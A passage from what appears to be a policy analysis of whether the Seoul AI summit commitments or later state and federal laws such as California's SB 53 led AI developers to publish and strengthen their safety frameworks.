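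On that reading, all three companies published where a law required it, as California's did, but not where a law required only a document for the regulator. Mistral's promise to governments at Seoul that it would publish made no visible difference.

The pattern is less clear for the other companies. Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough for the state laws to cover them, yet METR listed no new version from either in December 2025, when SB 53 was weeks from taking effect. They may have thought their existing frameworks were good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised most often, but their models also came closest to the thresholds in their own frameworks, so they would have had to revise with or without a law.

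No law has made up for the missing frameworks either. Inflection is probably too small for the state laws to cover, and the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu have their main markets elsewhere. By contrast, official recognition had probably helped persuade G42, Naver and Cohere to produce frameworks, though EU and California legislators could barely reach them.

### Whether the laws copied Seoul

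Governments may have tried recognition, found it too weak, and turned to law. Supporters of the summits instead see the Seoul commitments as a template that legislators later adopted. If they are right, the summits deserve some credit for the later laws, and it is unfair to judge Seoul only by what companies did voluntarily.

The contents fit the second reading well. SB 53 requires a framework to cover thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, internal governance and the security of "unreleased model weights". The Seoul text covers each of these and uses the same phrase about weights. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed. Legislators agreed on such frameworks while interest in them was fading at the summits, so the idea no longer depended on the summits.

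But the laws' resemblance to the Seoul commitments doesn't prove that legislators drew on them. The phrase about weights also appears in the promises that companies made to the White House in July 2023, and both the first frameworks and California's SB 1047 came before the Seoul summit. Legislators could have relied on these earlier sources alone.

Seoul probably contributed by making it normal for developers to publish safety frameworks. Five companies on METR's list had published one when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and twelve had by the time he signed SB 53 a year later. The Paris deadline had prompted most of those frameworks. In SB 53's findings, legislators described publishing frameworks as something the major developers already did voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported consistently enough. It is much harder for a company to call a duty unworkable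 when it and most of its rivals have been carrying out a version of it for months.

SB 53 was also narrower than SB 1047, which may explain Newsom's signature better than any summit does. Some of the industry had also come to support the approach. MultiState reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. Companies may have accepted it because it requires little of them beyond what they already do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common state standard wherever they operate, because following separate rules for each state would be inconvenient.

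The summits made new laws easier to pass, but the laws led to most of the changes that followed. Legislators would very likely have made frameworks compulsory without Seoul, perhaps a year or so later and against more resistance. Companies showed little sign of improving weak frameworks because of what they had signed at Seoul, and two of the weakest improved when laws applied. American legislators did not adopt the Seoul promise to stop, which companies were already giving up.

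That may change, because some members of Congress now want to go further than the Seoul text. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have given the federal government power over model releases but overridden state laws. By 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Under the strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, models would have to meet official safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The government would set the threshold, run the tests and decide whether a company had to stop, all of which the Seoul signatories had kept for themselves. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became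 law, and it had a single Republican sponsor.
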